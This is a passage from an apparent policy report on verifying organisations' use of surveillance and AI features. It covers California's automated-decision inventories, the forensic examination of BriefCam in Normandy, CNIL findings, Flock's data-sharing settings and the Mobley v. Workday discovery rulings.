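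These audits are better at finding bad entries than missing ones. A blank field is visible in the inventory itself, but an auditor needs a second source to find an omitted use. GAO's published error rates are therefore little help in estimating how many capabilities are missing from the inventories.

A 2021 GAO finding shows how an agency can answer wrongly in good faith. Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules* summarises the finding that agencies were using face recognition from non-federal partners without knowing exactly who those partners were. An employee who sends a photograph to another organisation for a search uses a capability that the employer's own software lacks and that the employer may never have paid for. Purchase records and version lists would not show this use, so somebody has to ask the employees.

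### California's zero

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems", which assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, for example on jobs, education, health care or criminal justice. For the first inventory, the state's technology department emailed 204 agencies a form containing the definition. Of these, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system (California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025)). The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* advised agencies that needed help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers.

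CalMatters (2025), a news outlet, pointed to two systems that made the result hard to believe. The corrections department was using COMPAS, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The employment department had paused benefits for 1.1 million people at the end of 2020 after Thomson Reuters software scored claimants for fraud. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said his department relied on what agencies reported and that, even where an agency has a contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

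The second inventory, in June 2026, listed six systems in use, including COMPAS, the Thomson Reuters fraud software and two products that California State University uses to detect cheating. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The first inventory therefore missed at least one system in use, despite a 97% response rate.

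The definition of high risk was the same both times, but the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes an added second stage in which staff prepared follow-up questions and met with the agencies that had reported systems. The department credits this more thorough review for the longer list. That is plausible, though agencies also had a reason to be more careful after the press named two of the missing systems. The meetings also can't fully explain the longer list if staff met only with agencies that had already reported something.

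One of the follow-up questions was "Are the ADS features enabled or used?", where ADS stands for automated decision system. It is a good question, but it would work better as two, because an agency that answers "yes" could mean either enabled or used.

The California Science Center, a state museum, had reported Avigilon Control Center 7, a video security product. It withdrew the entry after deciding that the product did not meet the legal definition, and added that its operations management had confirmed that the automated features were disabled and that there were no plans to enable them. The technology department agreed and left the product out of the inventory. This may well have been correct, but the published evidence that the features are off is an assurance from one group of employees to another. If somebody turns them on next month, the inventory won't show it until the next annual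 edition, and then only if the museum reports it.

### Making declarations more accurate

The obvious improvement is to compare the answers with a second source. The technology department could have found COMPAS and the fraud software in purchase records and asked why neither was on the list. As Porat's remark implies, a contract doesn't prove use, so the department should ask whether a purchased system is in use before listing it.

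Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many products both have missed. Suppose a questionnaire finds 12 AI products in an organisation and the purchase records show 15, with 9 products on both lists. Together the lists contain 18. If the two sources find products independently of each other, the questionnaire should find the same share of all products as it found of the purchased ones, which is 9 out of 15. The total is then about 12 ÷ (9/15) = 20, which leaves two products on neither list. Embedded capabilities break the independence assumption because a function that nobody ordered is likely to be missing from both lists, so the estimate will be too low.

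Version numbers are more useful than invoices for identifying embedded capabilities. Someone compiling an inventory who knew which copies of BriefCam were version 5.3 or later would have known which contained face recognition, without relying on anyone's memory. The vendor can list the functions added since the purchase, and the compiler can ask the deployer about each by name. A police unit that has never thought of its software as face recognition may still know whether anyone has loaded a photograph into it.

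The answer also depends on who is asked. A legal officer can interpret a definition but may never have opened the product, and an administrator who knows the settings may not know what staff do with them. Asking both takes more time, so a government with thousands of systems can probably do this only for capabilities that would do serious harm.

Penalties for omission should make respondents look harder, but California's longer list doesn't show that they do, because it followed closer questioning. Like penalties in a contract, they also deter little when detection is unlikely. With BriefCam the chance of detection was close to zero, so an officer who confessed had far more to lose than one who kept quiet. A deployer could offer amnesty to staff who declare past use by a fixed date and punish only omissions discovered later. That would be hard to accept where the use itself harmed people,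 and a police force can't promise immunity from prosecution on its own authority.

Heavy penalties would also encourage people to report everything. Six Californian agencies withdrew seven systems from the second inventory after review, so some over-reporting already happens. Some is tolerable, because a compiler can remove a wrong entry in an afternoon, while a missing one may stay missing for years.

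An easier measure is to have the person who signs a declaration record how they know it is true. "Face recognition is disabled" is more useful if the signatory adds who checked the setting, on which machine and on what date, because a verifier can then check the same machine.

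## Examining software installed on the deployer's own servers

A verifier with access to the deployer's own servers can read the settings, services and stored files directly. An examiner did this in December 2023 for Cœur Côte Fleurie, the group of communes in Normandy that used BriefCam. The installation had only two servers, but the examiner documented each step.

Rights groups and unions took the deployer to court six days after Disclose published its article about BriefCam. The deployer filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearing. The Tribunal administratif de Caen's *Ordonnance du 22 novembre 2023* (2023), an interim order from the regional administrative court, required it to erase the personal data in its BriefCam file within five days. It could keep one copy, which it had to lodge with the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The deployer then hired CNPP, a French consulting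 and training firm, to look for technical evidence of whether it had used face recognition.

### The examination, step by step

The first step is to secure the machines. In the examination described in CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*, one server ran the core of BriefCam and the other held its database. The deployer had shut both down before the examiner arrived. On the morning of 6 December, the deployer restarted them in front of a *commissaire de justice*, a court officer who officially records what they observe. The examiner worked on the deployer's premises, using the deployer's computer and network and accounts created that morning. At the end of the second day, the court officer took custody of the servers' disks.

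It would have been safer to copy the disks before anyone restarted the servers, and to keep a hash of the copy, but CNPP mentions no such copy. Restarting a server changes its files, and software that automatically deletes old log entries may immediately start deleting again.

The examiner then recorded the installed version, 6.2.32862.0. Comparing it with the vendor's release notes can establish what the software contains. The deployer said it had bought version 4.3 in August 2016. The release notes list face recognition as new in version 5.2, from April 2018, so the function must have arrived in an update. The interior ministry's inspectors dated it to version 5.3 and November 2018. If the release notes are right, the deployer could have used BriefCam for face searches up to seven months earlier than the inspectors' date implies. The function came switched on by default, as the inspectors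 also reported.

The examiner compared the screens with those in the user manual and found that the "Face Recognition" and "Face watchlists" menus were missing. A missing menu is weak evidence by itself, because the software may hide menus from some accounts. The administration interface gave better evidence, because three settings related to face recognition had values opposite to their defaults, which matches the instructions in the administrator's guide for disabling the function.

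The examiner also listed the software's services, the background programs that do its work and may keep running even when a feature's button is hidden. The three services that handled face recognition had all stopped. CNPP points out that the list's "Last Update" column only shows when the display last refreshed, though an examiner could easily mistake it for the date of the change.

To search for a face in BriefCam, a user adds a "watchlist" with a picture of the person. The audit log records the time and account for each new watchlist. The examiner filtered the log and found one face watchlist, which an IT department account named "TIC" had created on 28 February 2023 at 16:20 and deleted within the same minute.

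The examiner then checked the log against the database, which stores more precise times. The account created the watchlist at 16:20:10.83 and deleted it at 16:20:18.71, just under eight seconds later. A separate database table for face watchlists contained four rows, all marked "type 2". The vendor said that BriefCam automatically creates a type 2 row whenever a user opens a new case, and that a real watchlist would be type 1. If that is correct, no face watchlist existed on the day of the examination.

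The search for leftover files was short. The vendor told the examiner which folder stores the face images that users upload, and the folder was empty.

The last step is to try the function. The examination failed at this step because BriefCam could no longer import video, probably as a result of the abrupt shutdown and restart. The vendor's support staff spent an afternoon trying to repair it, but it was still broken when the court officer took the disks.

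CNPP concluded that the deployer had not "actively exploited" face recognition during the 365 days before the examination. It also described the February watchlist as a single use of the function. The two statements are compatible only if "actively exploited" means more than "used".

### How far the evidence supports that conclusion

The log went back only to December 2022, so the conclusion doesn't cover anything earlier. The deployer could have had face recognition since April 2018, about 68 months before the examination, and the log covers only the last 12 of those months. It may cover a larger share of the time the deployer had the function, because CNPP doesn't record when the deployer installed the update that added it.

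Even within those 12 months, nobody established when the function was turned off. The watchlist menu disappears when an administrator disables face recognition, so the function was almost certainly enabled on 28 February 2023, and at least the IT department could reach it. Somebody turned it off between that day and 6 December, perhaps as early as March or perhaps after the lawsuit began. The date matters a good deal if the deployer claims that the function was always off. Windows event logs, the modification times of configuration files or an old backup might have narrowed the range, but CNPP reports no attempt to date the change.

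The log itself could also have been altered. The administration interface has no button for editing or deleting entries, but two database accounts could write to the table that holds them, and the passwords for those accounts were in the server's event logs. Anyone who could read the event logs and reach the database could have removed an entry. Checking the log against the database wouldn't reveal the deletion, because the log screen displays the same table. A tamper-evident log, which makes later edits detectable, would have helped.

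The February entry is some evidence against tampering. Anyone deleting face searches to protect the deployer would probably have deleted it too, since it was the most awkward entry left. A careful person might have kept it to make the log look genuine, but nothing else in the examination suggests this.

The empty folder and the watchlist table are much weaker evidence than they seem. The February watchlist appears in the log but in neither of these places, so they can show only watchlists that nobody has deleted. The court had also ordered the deployer to erase personal data two weeks earlier. If the deployer obeyed, the folder would be empty however many faces it had held.

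The table's four rows suggest that somebody had deleted material. If BriefCam adds a row for every new case, four rows mean four cases, and the examiner may have opened some of those. Yet the deployer said in a press statement, quoted by the Tribunal administratif de Caen, that it relied on BriefCam daily to advance investigations. Staff may have reused the same few cases for years, but they more likely deleted old ones, perhaps because of the court's order.

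A verifier can learn almost nothing about the settings from the failed test, because a failed face search is informative only if other searches on the same machine work. A proper test would use a photograph of a volunteer and a short video that includes the volunteer. The examiner would first run a permitted search, for example by colour of clothing, and then attempt the face search.

With a disposable copy of the system, the examiner could also turn face recognition on, run a search, turn it off again and check what remained in the log, the table and the folder. This would show whether the log records changes of settings, and it would test the vendor's explanation of the type 2 rows, which CNPP had to take on trust. BriefCam needs particular graphics hardware and a licence, so a copy may not run elsewhere. In that case, the examiner can copy the disks, store the copy safely and experiment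 on the original machine.

The deployer also chose the examiner, and the report's introduction describes the report as evidence that justifies the claim of non-use, which is a poor way to frame an open question. However, CNPP disclosed the February watchlist and the exposed passwords, neither of which helped its client.

On balance, the examination makes regular face recognition in 2023 unlikely. The simplest explanation of the eight seconds is that someone in the IT department tried the function or checked whether it was there. But the department may have shared the account, so the log may not identify the person. The log also doesn't record whether the search returned anything.

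The examination also addressed a narrower question than the one before the court. The judge in Caen had objected to software that could identify and follow people by characteristics such as height, skin colour, clothing and way of moving. BriefCam can do this with face recognition off, so a deployer can prove that one function is off and still lose the case. In another case, a BriefCam system in Moirans flagged loitering and unattended objects. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble ruled that deployment unlawful in its *Décision du 24 janvier 2025* (2025), according to ID Tech's *French Court Rules Briefcam’s AI Surveillance System Illegal*.

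### A log that held more than the inspectors were told

The ministry's inspectors had relied on declarations partly because the vendor told them that BriefCam's audit log does not trace the use of individual functions. Duthe and colleagues list face recognition among those functions. Yet two months before the inspectors finished, the examiner in Normandy had found the entry "Face watch list created" in the same product's log.

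Both accounts could be true. The log may record the creation of a watchlist but not the search that follows, or older versions may have recorded less than version 6.2. The vendor may also have thought the inspectors were asking about something else, such as an administrator switching the function on. Even so, a user has to add a face before searching for it, so if a copy kept a log of new face watchlists, that log would be a good guide to face searches on that copy.

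The inspectors could have tested this method on the one case they knew about. The face search that followed the riots of summer 2023 was still within the log's 365-day limit in February 2024. If the log on that computer contained a face watchlist from the right week, the method worked, and an empty log at another unit would have been evidence that the unit had not used face search. If not, the inspectors would have learned that the log was useless for this purpose.

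Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle. The two forces had 29 licences that included face recognition. The Normandy examination took two days, so at that pace 29 examinations would take 58 working days, or about ten for each of the six inspectors. Reading one filtered log takes far less time, though the inspectors would have needed technical help.

A vendor's description of its own log is therefore worth checking on a live copy before anyone designs an inquiry around it. Even an honest vendor's support staff may describe a different version, or answer a slightly different question from the one the verifier had in mind.

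### Arriving after the equipment has gone

The CNIL ran its own investigation of the ministry. On 15 November 2023, the day after Disclose's article, it decided to inspect. It sent a questionnaire on 6 December, which the ministry answered on 18 March 2024. According to the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), its inspectors visited the gendarmerie's central criminal intelligence unit on 21 May. The unit had uninstalled its BriefCam equipment in March, so the inspectors could observe nothing.

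The removal may not have been an attempt to hide anything. The gendarmerie had suspended BriefCam on 17 November 2023, and the ministry later told Saintoul that it removed the software while waiting for a firmer legal basis. But removing software from a machine under investigation destroys evidence whatever the motive. The CNIL could have asked the ministry in November to keep the disks or export the audit logs, and a log from that month would have gone back to November 2022.

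Such a log might also have resolved a discrepancy in dates. The unit told the CNIL that it had used face recognition only once, during the riots. It added that the function worked more like a search for similar appearance, partly because it accepted a photograph of a person from behind. The CNIL replied that an annex among the ministry's papers seemed to contradict this and confirm a real face recognition search in a criminal investigation. The CNIL dates the annex 10 January 2023, but the riots took place that summer, so the annex cannot describe them.

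If the date is right, the annex describes an earlier search, the unit's account is false, and there were at least two unlawful searches. But somebody may have typed the wrong year, as people often do in early January, and several details favour this explanation. The annex was in a file labelled with the initials of one of the inspectorates, whose inquiry ran from November 2023 to February 2024, so a status note from 10 January 2024 would fit well. Duthe and colleagues also record that the unit, which had received BriefCam before face recognition was added, updated its licence in June 2023. If face recognition arrived with that update, the unit could not have used it in January 2023.

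The unit told the CNIL that an update in 2022 had added the function, which weakens the last point. The CNIL doesn't discuss the date. It uses the annex mainly to dispute the claim that the function was only a similarity search, and its formal finding mentions one use, in summer 2023. A typing error is the more likely explanation, but confirming it would require the original file or the January log entries. By the visit in May 2024, even an intact machine with the default settings would have kept entries only from May 2023 onwards.

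### Removal and deactivation

The CNIL found that the ministry had used video-analysis software without first sending the CNIL the required compliance commitments or carrying out impact assessments. It also found that the ministry had broken the law on biometric data, both by the search in summer 2023 and by failing to prevent the use of face recognition, which the vendor had supplied switched on. Leaving face recognition enabled was therefore a breach even in units where nobody had used it, and a deployer in that position cannot defend itself by showing an empty usage log.

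The ministry had two months to take adequate measures. The CNIL suggested disabling the function from an administrator account so that ordinary users could not run it, and automatically alerting the organisation responsible for the data if anybody reactivated it. Ideally, the ministry would use a version of the software without the function. The CNIL's public summary, *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024), describes the choice as removing the function or restricting it.

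The first suggestion, disabling a function at administrator level, does little if the person who might misuse it has the administrator's password. The ministry's inspectors noted in passing that in most of the police units with BriefCam, the users were also its administrators (Duthe and colleagues). The ministry would first have to give the two roles to different people. As for the alert, the police run BriefCam on dedicated computers without an internet connection. Unless those computers are on an internal network, an alert would stay on the machine until somebody came to read it.

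A court in Lille considered a stronger form of deactivation a week after the Caen order. The city of Roubaix had BriefCam and 470 cameras, and the claimants asked the judge to stop it from using the software. The judge refused in the Tribunal administratif de Lille's *Ordonnance du 29 novembre 2023* (2023). The city had produced a sworn statement from its head of security that it had never used the software for face recognition. It also pointed to a CNIL visit in April 2023 that had led to no sanction, and said it had used BriefCam 23 times in the past year, only to search for number plates at the request of criminal investigators. It also submitted a letter in which Lumatech, the reseller, stated that face detection was off and that turning it on required an administrator account the city did not have.

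The reseller's letter is the best of this evidence because it describes an obstacle the city could not remove alone. But the reseller had an interest in protecting its customer, and no technician appears to have checked the letter's claims for the court. The letter also describes the system as it was in November 2023 without giving the date the function was switched off.

| What stops a face search | What it takes to start one | What a verifier can check |
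|---|---|---|
| A written ban | A user ignores the ban | The text of the ban and who received it |
| The deployer's administrator turned the function off | The same person changes the settings back | Settings and services on the day of the visit |
| A reseller turned it off and keeps the administrator account | The reseller agrees, or somebody obtains the password | Settings, and the list of accounts |
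| The installed version lacks the function | Somebody obtains and installs another version | Version number, and hashes of the program files |
| The deployer has removed the software | Somebody reinstalls it | The disks, and later purchases |

Finding that a function has been removed is stronger evidence that it will stay unavailable than finding it switched off, because removal is harder to reverse and more people would notice the reversal. If the servers at Cœur Côte Fleurie had stayed in service, one person with the administrator's password could have changed three settings back after the examiner left, and only the deployer would have known. To restore a function that the software lacks, a deployer usually needs new program files, and often a new licence from a vendor that keeps its own sales records.

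Removal can also fail. A later update may restore the function, which is how most French users first got it, or the deployer may have kept the old installation files. A vendor may also sell a product as lacking a function that is only locked. In December 2023 BriefCam announced a licence option that excludes face recognition. The announcement, which the CNIL quotes, describes the function as "completely disabled" and excluded from the interface and the algorithms. A verifier should check whether the face-matching files are still on the disk. If they are, the function is still installed, and only the licence check prevents its use.

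The licence is worth reading in any case. The city of Nice argued before the Tribunal administratif de Nice that it had never activated the licence needed for face recognition in BriefCam. A dated licence file could support such a claim for earlier years, for which the audit log has expired. The report on the examination in Normandy mentions no licence check.

Removing the software also makes its past use harder to examine, as the gendarmerie's empty equipment showed, so the disks have to be copied first. Cœur Côte Fleurie came closest to doing this properly, because placing the disks in the court officer's custody took the system out of service and preserved the remaining evidence.

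### What happened afterwards

Canon, which owns BriefCam, stopped including face recognition in copies of the software sold in France from 1 January 2024. Besides the ministry, the CNIL inspected eight municipalities and found no use of face recognition, but it served formal notices on six of them for other breaches (CNIL). The CNIL does not appear to have announced whether the ministry complied with the notice it received.

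In June 2025 the ministry told Saintoul that the gendarmerie had not reinstalled BriefCam but might if it bought new licences. A small number of police units still used the software, and only individually authorised staff had access. The manufacturer had agreed to block the face recognition module in the French version. The ministry was developing a replacement, Système V, without face or number-plate recognition.

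None of this establishes what software is on the computers the police still use. Canon's decision applies to new sales, and the ministry did not mention upgrading or inspecting the older copies in its answer. A technician could determine the current state of each copy in about an hour by reading the version number, the three settings and the list of services.

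## Checking settings and records held by the vendor

The court officer in Normandy could take BriefCam's disks into custody because they were in the deployer's building. When a product runs in the vendor's cloud, the disks may also hold many other customers' data, and neither the deployer nor a verifier can normally get physical access to them. The vendor's staff install updates when they choose and may be able to change a customer's settings, while the deployer sees only what the administration interface shows.

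Hosting also makes some checks easier, because a verifier with a read-only account doesn't have to visit anybody's premises. The deployer can't easily edit records on the vendor's computers, so those records are better evidence against the deployer than a log on the deployer's own server, though they are worse evidence against the vendor.

### Comparing settings with an approved baseline

A verifier can cover a whole year by collecting the settings repeatedly and comparing each copy with a baseline, a saved set of values that an authorized person has approved.

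Suppose the transport authority with 100 workstations moves its video analysis to the vendor's cloud. An auditor exports all the settings through the programming interface, and the authority's managers approve a value for each one. A program repeats the export every night. It sorts the settings into a fixed order and ignores entries that always differ, such as the time of the export, because otherwise every comparison would show a change. It also sends the auditor a hash of each export, so that nobody at the authority can alter an old one undetected.

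One morning the comparison might look like this:

| Setting | Approved value | Exported value |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching, whole account | Off | Off |
| Face matching, depot staff | Inherits from account | On |
| Access for vendor's support staff | Off | Missing |
| Searches by other agencies | Not in the baseline | On |

Somebody has overridden the account-wide setting for the depot staff, and an auditor who read only that setting would miss the override. The value for support staff is missing, but their access may still be on, since the vendor may have renamed or moved the setting. Nobody at the authority has approved searches by other agencies, perhaps because the vendor added that setting last week. A program that looked up only the approved setting names would never report that setting, so the comparison has to include names that appear only in the export.

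The program should also raise an alarm when the export fails. Otherwise an expired password looks the same as a year without changes. Like the alerts that a contract can require, the alarms should cover only the important settings and go to someone who can't change those settings.

Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, has offered a setting that a program can read in this way. Microsoft may store customers' prompts and the models' answers to look for abuse, but it lets approved customers have that storage turned off. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, these customers can confirm the change by requesting a description of their Azure resource on the web portal or with a command. If storage is off, the list of capabilities in the description includes the attribute "ContentLogging" with the value "false".

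The attribute appears only when storage is off, so a program that searches for "ContentLogging: true" will never find it, and its author may wrongly conclude that storage is off. The program has to treat a missing attribute as "on". This design is sensible because a failed export or a renamed attribute then causes a false alarm rather than false reassurance. But the attribute shows only how Microsoft has configured the resource, and the customer still has to trust that the storage system follows that configuration.

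No comparison of hosted settings can detect a fault that lets outsiders search the data while the interface shows "off", because the nightly export will still match the baseline. To discover the fault, a verifier needs records of what people did in the system.

### The lookup settings in Mountain View

Flock calls the two settings that exposed Mountain View's cameras "national lookup" and "statewide lookup". Both were on from 14 August 2024. National lookup stayed on until sometime that November, and statewide lookup until 5 January 2026. According to a police report to the city council, quoted in the Mountain View Voice, a "single click" in the administration interface could turn either setting on or off. The report adds that Flock's representatives could not say how the settings came to be on, because the relevant logs did not exist when the first camera was installed. They also could not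 explain how national lookup went off.

Mountain View and Flock Safety disagree about who was responsible. The city blamed "a system failure on Flock Safety's part", while a Flock spokeswoman said the settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). Without a log of changes, neither side can prove its account.

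Both settings were on from the day the first camera started working, which suggests they were defaults or were chosen during set-up rather than switched on later. Statewide lookup covered 29 of the 30 cameras. The city installed the last one on 16 January, after the police had turned the setting off, so new cameras seem to have inherited the setting. The police say that nobody from Flock mentioned either lookup tool in any meeting or training session. If so, a police employee is unlikely to have chosen the settings knowingly, but may still have accepted them without noticing.

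In an email to California agencies on 3 February, Flock Safety (2026) wrote that sharing settings are "fully visible at all times to every agency" through the interface and the audit logs. This is compatible with the police account, because the interface may have shown statewide lookup as on for nearly 17 months while nobody at the department knew to look for it. But that claim covers only the current state of a setting. A month later, in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock Safety conceded that because of "earlier limitations in technical logging" it could not always determine why outsiders had gained access. In the same post, the company states that it does not share customer data without explicit permission, but it can't show that a customer gave permission if it can't tell who changed the sharing setting.

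The police had also been auditing outside access to their data at "random intervals", according to the council report, and had found no violations. This is hard to understand, because there were about 1,500 unauthorised searches a day, or some 600,000 between December 2024 and December 2025. The Mountain View Voice found that one approved agency, the El Cajon police, made about 7,000 searches in the same period. If all of the roughly 75 approved agencies had searched as often, they would have made about 525,000 searches, and more than half of all outside searches would have come from agencies without approval. An auditor who checked ten random searches against the list of approved agencies would then have missed the problem less than once in a thousand attempts.

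El Cajon may not be typical, but even if only one outside search in ten lacked approval, a sample of 50 would have had about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. So probably either the auditors didn't compare names with the approved list, or the records they read left out the unapproved agencies. It isn't clear from the council report which happened.

A "network" audit finally exposed the settings. The city says the police started it themselves, while the chief of the Mountain View Police Department told the Mountain View Voice that the newspaper's July 2025 request for search records had partly prompted it. Statewide lookup stayed on for at least five months after that request. The chief later wrote in a letter to residents that he had given assurances "not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". The department had a policy of approving each agency, and seems to have assumed that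 the settings matched it.

### A setting that came back on

Checking the settings once at the start would have helped Mountain View, but it wasn't enough in Ventura County, where the sheriff's office disabled national lookup in June 2023. According to the office's *Flock Safety Automated License Plate Readers and Data Security* (2026), the feature was on again from 19 February to 19 March 2025, and agencies outside California queried the county's data just over 364,000 times. In 299 of those searches, the stated reason referred to immigration enforcement. Flock could not determine whether any query had matched a plate in the county's data.

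Flock told the sheriff that a county administrator, a Flock employee or a software bug could have turned the feature on. The sheriff's office investigated its own staff and ruled out the administrator. That investigation wasn't independent, but Flock also told the sheriff that other agencies had experienced similar problems. Administrators at several agencies could have made the same mistake, though a cause on Flock's side seems more likely. The access probably ended because Flock removed national lookup for every California agency in March 2025, not because anyone in Ventura had noticed it.

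The sheriff's office ran its audit in February 2026, only after hearing that other agencies had found the fault. It could have heard in November 2025, when the Santa Cruz police chief told that city's council that a national search tool had exposed data from agencies across California. *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*, by Van Pelt, a persistent critic of Flock, quotes the statement and adds that Santa Cruz later denied having the email in which Flock had reportedly notified it. The chief also said Flock had told his department that the violations ceased on 11 February 2025. Ventura's violations began eight days later. A vendor's assurance that a fault has ended may not be true for every customer, so each customer has to check its own account.

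Flock now says it permanently logs every change to sharing settings, and that neither an agency nor Flock can enable sharing between California agencies and those outside the state. Removing the option is a better safeguard than asking hundreds of agencies to leave it off. A grand jury report published by the San Mateo County Superior Court found that most of the recent improvements among local agencies came from Flock's stronger defaults, while the agencies' own audits varied in scope and rigour. But when a vendor changes every customer's system at once, a single mistake can affect all of them, and outsiders can't inspect the code to confirm that the option is gone.

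### How often to check

Suppose a setting is on for *d* consecutive days and somebody checks it every *T* days. When the setting comes on, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T*. The check finds the setting on if the wait is shorter than *d*, so the probability of catching it is *d* / *T*, or 1 if *d* is greater than *T*.

The table applies this to national lookup, assuming 90 days for Mountain View and 28 days for Ventura County. The last column uses the eight-second face watchlist at Cœur Côte Fleurie.

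| Time between checks | 90 days | 28 days | 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 8% | 1 in 3.9 million |
| Three months | 99% | 31% | 1 in 980,000 |
| 30 days | 100% | 93% | 1 in 324,000 |
| One day | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10,800 |
| One hour | 100% | 100% | 1 in 450 |

A monthly check is enough to catch a setting that somebody leaves on by accident, but no practical schedule of checks will catch one that is on for eight seconds. A verifier who cares about such brief use needs a log that records every change as it happens.

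The formula assumes the setting comes on at a time unrelated to the checks. A deployer who knows the auditor looks at midnight can turn the capability off at 11.50 and on again at 12.10, and the auditor will never see it. Checking at unpredictable times prevents this. If the checks happen at random, on average once every *T* days, the chance of catching the setting is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). This is only 63% when *d* equals *T*, compared with 100% for a regular schedule, so the auditor is less certain to catch a setting left on by accident but makes evasion harder. One check a day at a random hour is a good compromise, since it can't miss anything that stays on for two days.

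The formula also assumes that the check covers the setting. Statewide lookup was on in Mountain View for 509 days, so by the formula even a yearly check would have caught it. The department audited more often than that and missed it, apparently because none of those audits included the setting. If the relevant setting has only a probability *r* of being on the auditor's checklist, the chance of detection is *r* times the figure in the table. Using the same checklist more often doesn't raise *r*, but exporting all the settings does, provided that somebody reviews the unfamiliar names.

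A check can't undo what happened while a setting was on, so it matters how often a deployer checks. Outsiders queried Ventura's data about 13,000 times a day. If somebody had reset the feature as soon as a check found it, about 6,500 queries would have gone through on average with daily checks, about 45,000 with weekly checks and about 195,000 with monthly checks. The sheriff's office has since started checking its settings and access logs every day. Daily checks seem about right for a setting that gives strangers access to personal data, and a program can do most of the checking.

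### What Workday could disclose about its customers

A vendor that hosts its product may also know which customers have switched a capability on, information that no single deployer could give a verifier. The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* has tested how much of this information a court can obtain.

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI screening was more likely to reject applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40. The court has since provisionally allowed other older applicants to join his age discrimination claim. To decide who could join, the parties had to find out which employers had screened applicants with AI. A list of Workday's customers couldn't show this, because customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the features, according to a Workday statement that the U.S. District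 Court for the Northern District of California (2025) cited in May.

On 29 July 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate technology platform, HR Dive reports. Lin let Workday leave out a customer if the company could "determine definitively" that the customer had received no scores or rankings from the features, according to the Livermore Vine.

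The exception deals well with the difference between enabling a feature and using it. Workday can easily find out which employers enabled a feature, so the list starts with them. An employer that never used the feature can come off the list only if Workday has records to prove it. If the records are missing, the employer stays on, so applicants don't lose their claim because of gaps in records they didn't keep.

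The next dispute was about confidentiality. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to pick the employers they had applied to from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday replied that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers and could harm its competitive position (HR Dive). Lin accepted in her *Notice of Tentative Ruling* of 26 August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that publishing the general customer list could do harm, even if it didn't show which customers had enabled AI. She proposed that applicants type in the employers' names instead. An outside administrator would then compare the names with a confidential list from Workday.

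Lin adopted this plan two days later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), and made Workday pay for matching the typed names by hand. The list covers September 2020 to September 2025. It isn't "controlling", so the plaintiffs can dispute an omission and ask the court to decide. If the list is incomplete, Workday must also pay to rescreen the applicants the administrator had turned away. These terms let a verifier use a vendor's records without treating them as final.

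The tentative ruling referred throughout to employers that had "enabled" AI features, but the order refers to employers that "used" them. The order doesn't explain the change or define "used". If Workday reads the word narrowly, it could omit employers that had a feature on but for which it has no scores on record, which would reverse the July rule about missing evidence. The parties may all have meant the same thing by both words. A verifier who asks a vendor for such a list should still state whether it must contain customers that enabled a feature or only those that used it, and what the vendor should do when it can't tell.

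The customer list alone didn't resolve much. The plaintiffs received it on 7 October 2025, but by mid-January their lawyers had not subpoenaed any third parties. Lin rebuked them for this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

The plaintiffs also wanted data about the applicants, which could show whether the features had disadvantaged older people. On 29 May 2026 a second judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party to a lawsuit must hand over only what it possesses or controls. Workday's standard contract says that customers own their content, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the ruling also relied on the fact that each customer's data is stored in an isolated section of the system. The contract permitted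 Workday to disclose data under a court order. But Beeler held that this permission gave Workday no right to obtain the data on demand, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Workday said the data belonged to its customers, but some of the employers that had received subpoenas by then told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together. The ruling concerned legal control, not whether Workday's engineers could reach the data, so a different contract might have changed the result. A deployer that wants outsiders to be able to check its claims can agree with the vendor in advance on which of them will answer such requests.

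### What Microsoft could see of the Israeli military's use

Sometimes the vendor itself investigates a customer. In May 2025, after some of its employees protested, Microsoft reported on a review of its work for Israel's defence ministry. It had interviewed staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in clouds run by other companies.

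In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's own computers, through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft began a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, wrote to employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

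Smith wrote that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not looked at the ministry's content during the review. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Cloud providers charge largely by use, so a cloud bill is evidence of use, unlike an invoice for 40 face recognition licences. But a bill can't show whether the stored files were phone calls, or whether an AI service was transcribing them or translating office memos.

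Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services, and said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A vendor whose software runs on the deployer's own servers usually couldn't have done this remotely. However, the Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Disabling the subscriptions could stop the unit from using those services on Azure, but not from using similar ones elsewhere.

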